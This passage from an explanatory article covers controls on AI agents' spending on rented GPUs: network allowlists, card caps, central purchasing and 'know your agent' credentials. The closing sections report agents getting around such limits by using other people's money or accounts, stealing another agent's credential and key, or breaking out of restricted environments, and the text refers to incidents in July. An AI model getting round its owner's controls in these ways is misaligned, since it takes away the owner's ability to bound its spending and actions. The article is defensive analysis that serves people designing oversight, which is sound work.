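A supplier list is also a weak limit on a marketplace, since approving Vast.ai in effect approves thousands of hosts. SkyPilot has a setting that limits Vast.ai rentals to data centres, which at least excludes gaming PCs in people's homes.

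The owner can use network rules to let the agent's computer connect only to listed addresses, such as the company's own systems and one approved cloud. If RunPod's address isn't on the list, the agent can't use a RunPod key from that computer. Unlike a spending cap on a card, this works no matter who is paying.

But a list of approved addresses doesn't control what the agent does at those addresses. Many websites run programs for their users, including some that developers can hardly work without. GitHub, for example, stores code and runs it on its own servers. Some agents also use outside tools through the AI company's servers, and those requests don't pass through the owner's network.

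The rules don't automatically cover machines the agent rents, either. If it rents a GPU server at the approved cloud and that server has open internet access, programs on it can contact any provider. An owner can restrict those machines too. On AWS, SkyPilot can place them on private networks with no direct internet connection.

Mercury lets owners limit requests for card details to particular internet addresses, so an agent that copied its Mercury key to a rented machine couldn't use it there to look up the card. The restriction doesn't stop the agent from using a card number it has already read.

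With central purchasing, the agent has no means of payment. It asks a person or a purchasing system for, say, eight GPUs for six hours, and that buyer chooses the supplier, pays, and gives the agent access to only the rented machine. The buyer can see the total rented across all suppliers, which no single supplier can.

Requiring a buyer to approve purchases works badly if the buyer approves requests without reading them. It also covers only new purchases, so it misses extra servers that an agent starts inside the company's existing CoreWeave organisation. It misses free trials too, because they involve no purchase.

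### "Know your agent" proposals

The agent's owner applies the controls described so far. "Know your agent" proposals would also let providers check an agent, by tying it to a responsible person or company and a stated authority. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) credits the phrase to Chaffer's 2025 proposal for identifying agents in blockchain services.

Such a credential could be a digitally signed statement that a named company allows an agent to rent GPUs for up to $200 a month until the end of December. The agent would present it to a GPU provider, which would check the signature, the expiry date and whether the company had cancelled the credential. The provider would also make the agent prove that it was the one named, for example by using a secret key, and check that the requested rental was within the credential's limits.

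No single organisation is the obvious issuer of an agent's credentials. A bank or payment company could confirm who the owner is, since it has often checked already. It wouldn't know what the owner wants the agent to do, so the owner would have to sign that part of the credential. An AI company could confirm which model the agent uses, but that wouldn't show the agent is allowed to spend money.

The monthly total would be hard to enforce. If the agent showed the same credential to three providers, each might allow $200 because it couldn't see purchases from the other two. To prevent this, the providers would have to report purchases to a shared service before starting a machine. A card issuer already keeps a running total, so a card cap is the more practical way to limit spending for now.

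Quadri's own system is open-source software for organisations that run agents. It keeps a tamper-evident log of what each agent did and whether it had permission. It also takes a digital fingerprint of the agent's instructions, model and tools, so it can detect changes made after someone approved the agent. That would help with a problem the signed statement leaves open, which is that an agent can change a lot while its name and owner stay the same.

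However, the system assumes that the operator is trustworthy, and in the first version the operator also verifies the records. A GPU provider would therefore have to take the owner's word for them. Quadri plans a form of independent certification later.

Adoption of agent credentials seems to be at an early stage. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* says the identity and permission frameworks agents would need in regulated finance "are still being built". The published sign-up rules of CoreWeave, Lambda, RunPod and Vast.ai don't require an agent credential. Ramp tells customers that their agents don't need a separate identity, because each acts with the permissions of the user who connected it.

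Shops may be further along than GPU clouds in limiting agents' payments. The payments company Fluxa reports that Etsy and the retailer URBN use Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens, which limit an agent's payment by merchant, time and amount. Such a token covers part of an agent's authority, but it doesn't show the shop who is responsible if something goes wrong.

### Do tight limits make agents less useful?

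SkyPilot argues that approval queues, manual reviews and rigid lists slow teams down, and its autoresearch experiment gives a rough idea of how much. With 16 GPUs, the agent took about 8 hours to reach the same best result that a simulated run on one GPU reached in about 72 hours, so a one-GPU limit would have delayed the result by nearly three days.

A spending cap would have done much less harm. At SkyPilot's estimated prices, the 16 GPUs cost about $33 an hour, so a $200 cap would have stopped them after about six hours. By then, the agent would have submitted between 550 and 700 experiments. Its error score had already fallen from 1.003 to about 0.975 after 560 experiments and ended at 0.974, so the last two hours barely improved it.

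Running out of money would have lost unusually little work on this job, because each experiment lasted five minutes and the agent kept whatever had worked. A single long training run might produce nothing useful if the money ran out when it was 75 per cent complete. The owner could save the model regularly, or raise the cap for that run and lower it afterwards.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* notes that an employee can ask for an exception, while an agent's card just declines the purchase. The agent can still ask its owner, but each request takes the owner's attention, and an owner who gets ten a day will probably start approving them automatically.

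PYMNTS also reports, citing Ramp's data, that out-of-policy spending incidents fell by 62 per cent over two years at companies using agents for expense management. Those figures seem to come largely from agents that check purchases. They don't show whether agents that make purchases stay within their limits, or how much useful work the limits prevent.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues for maximising what owners can safely delegate rather than how much freedom the agent has. An owner who knows they can lose at most $200 may let an agent run overnight. Without a cap, the same owner might want to approve every machine rental, and the agent would get less done.

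### When the agent has other money or credentials

Most of these limits work only if the agent uses what its owner gave it. If it uses someone else's money or account, as in the July incidents, it can get around the caps on the owner's card and wallet, the owner's purchasing system, and SkyPilot's list of allowed clouds.

An agent could fool even a provider that required a "know your agent" credential. If it stole another agent's credential and secret key, it could act with the authority of that agent's owner until someone noticed and cancelled the credential.

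Network rules are more reliable, because they can block the agent from reaching a provider even if it has a working card and key. They fail if the agent breaks out of its restricted environment or is already running on a machine the owner doesn't control.
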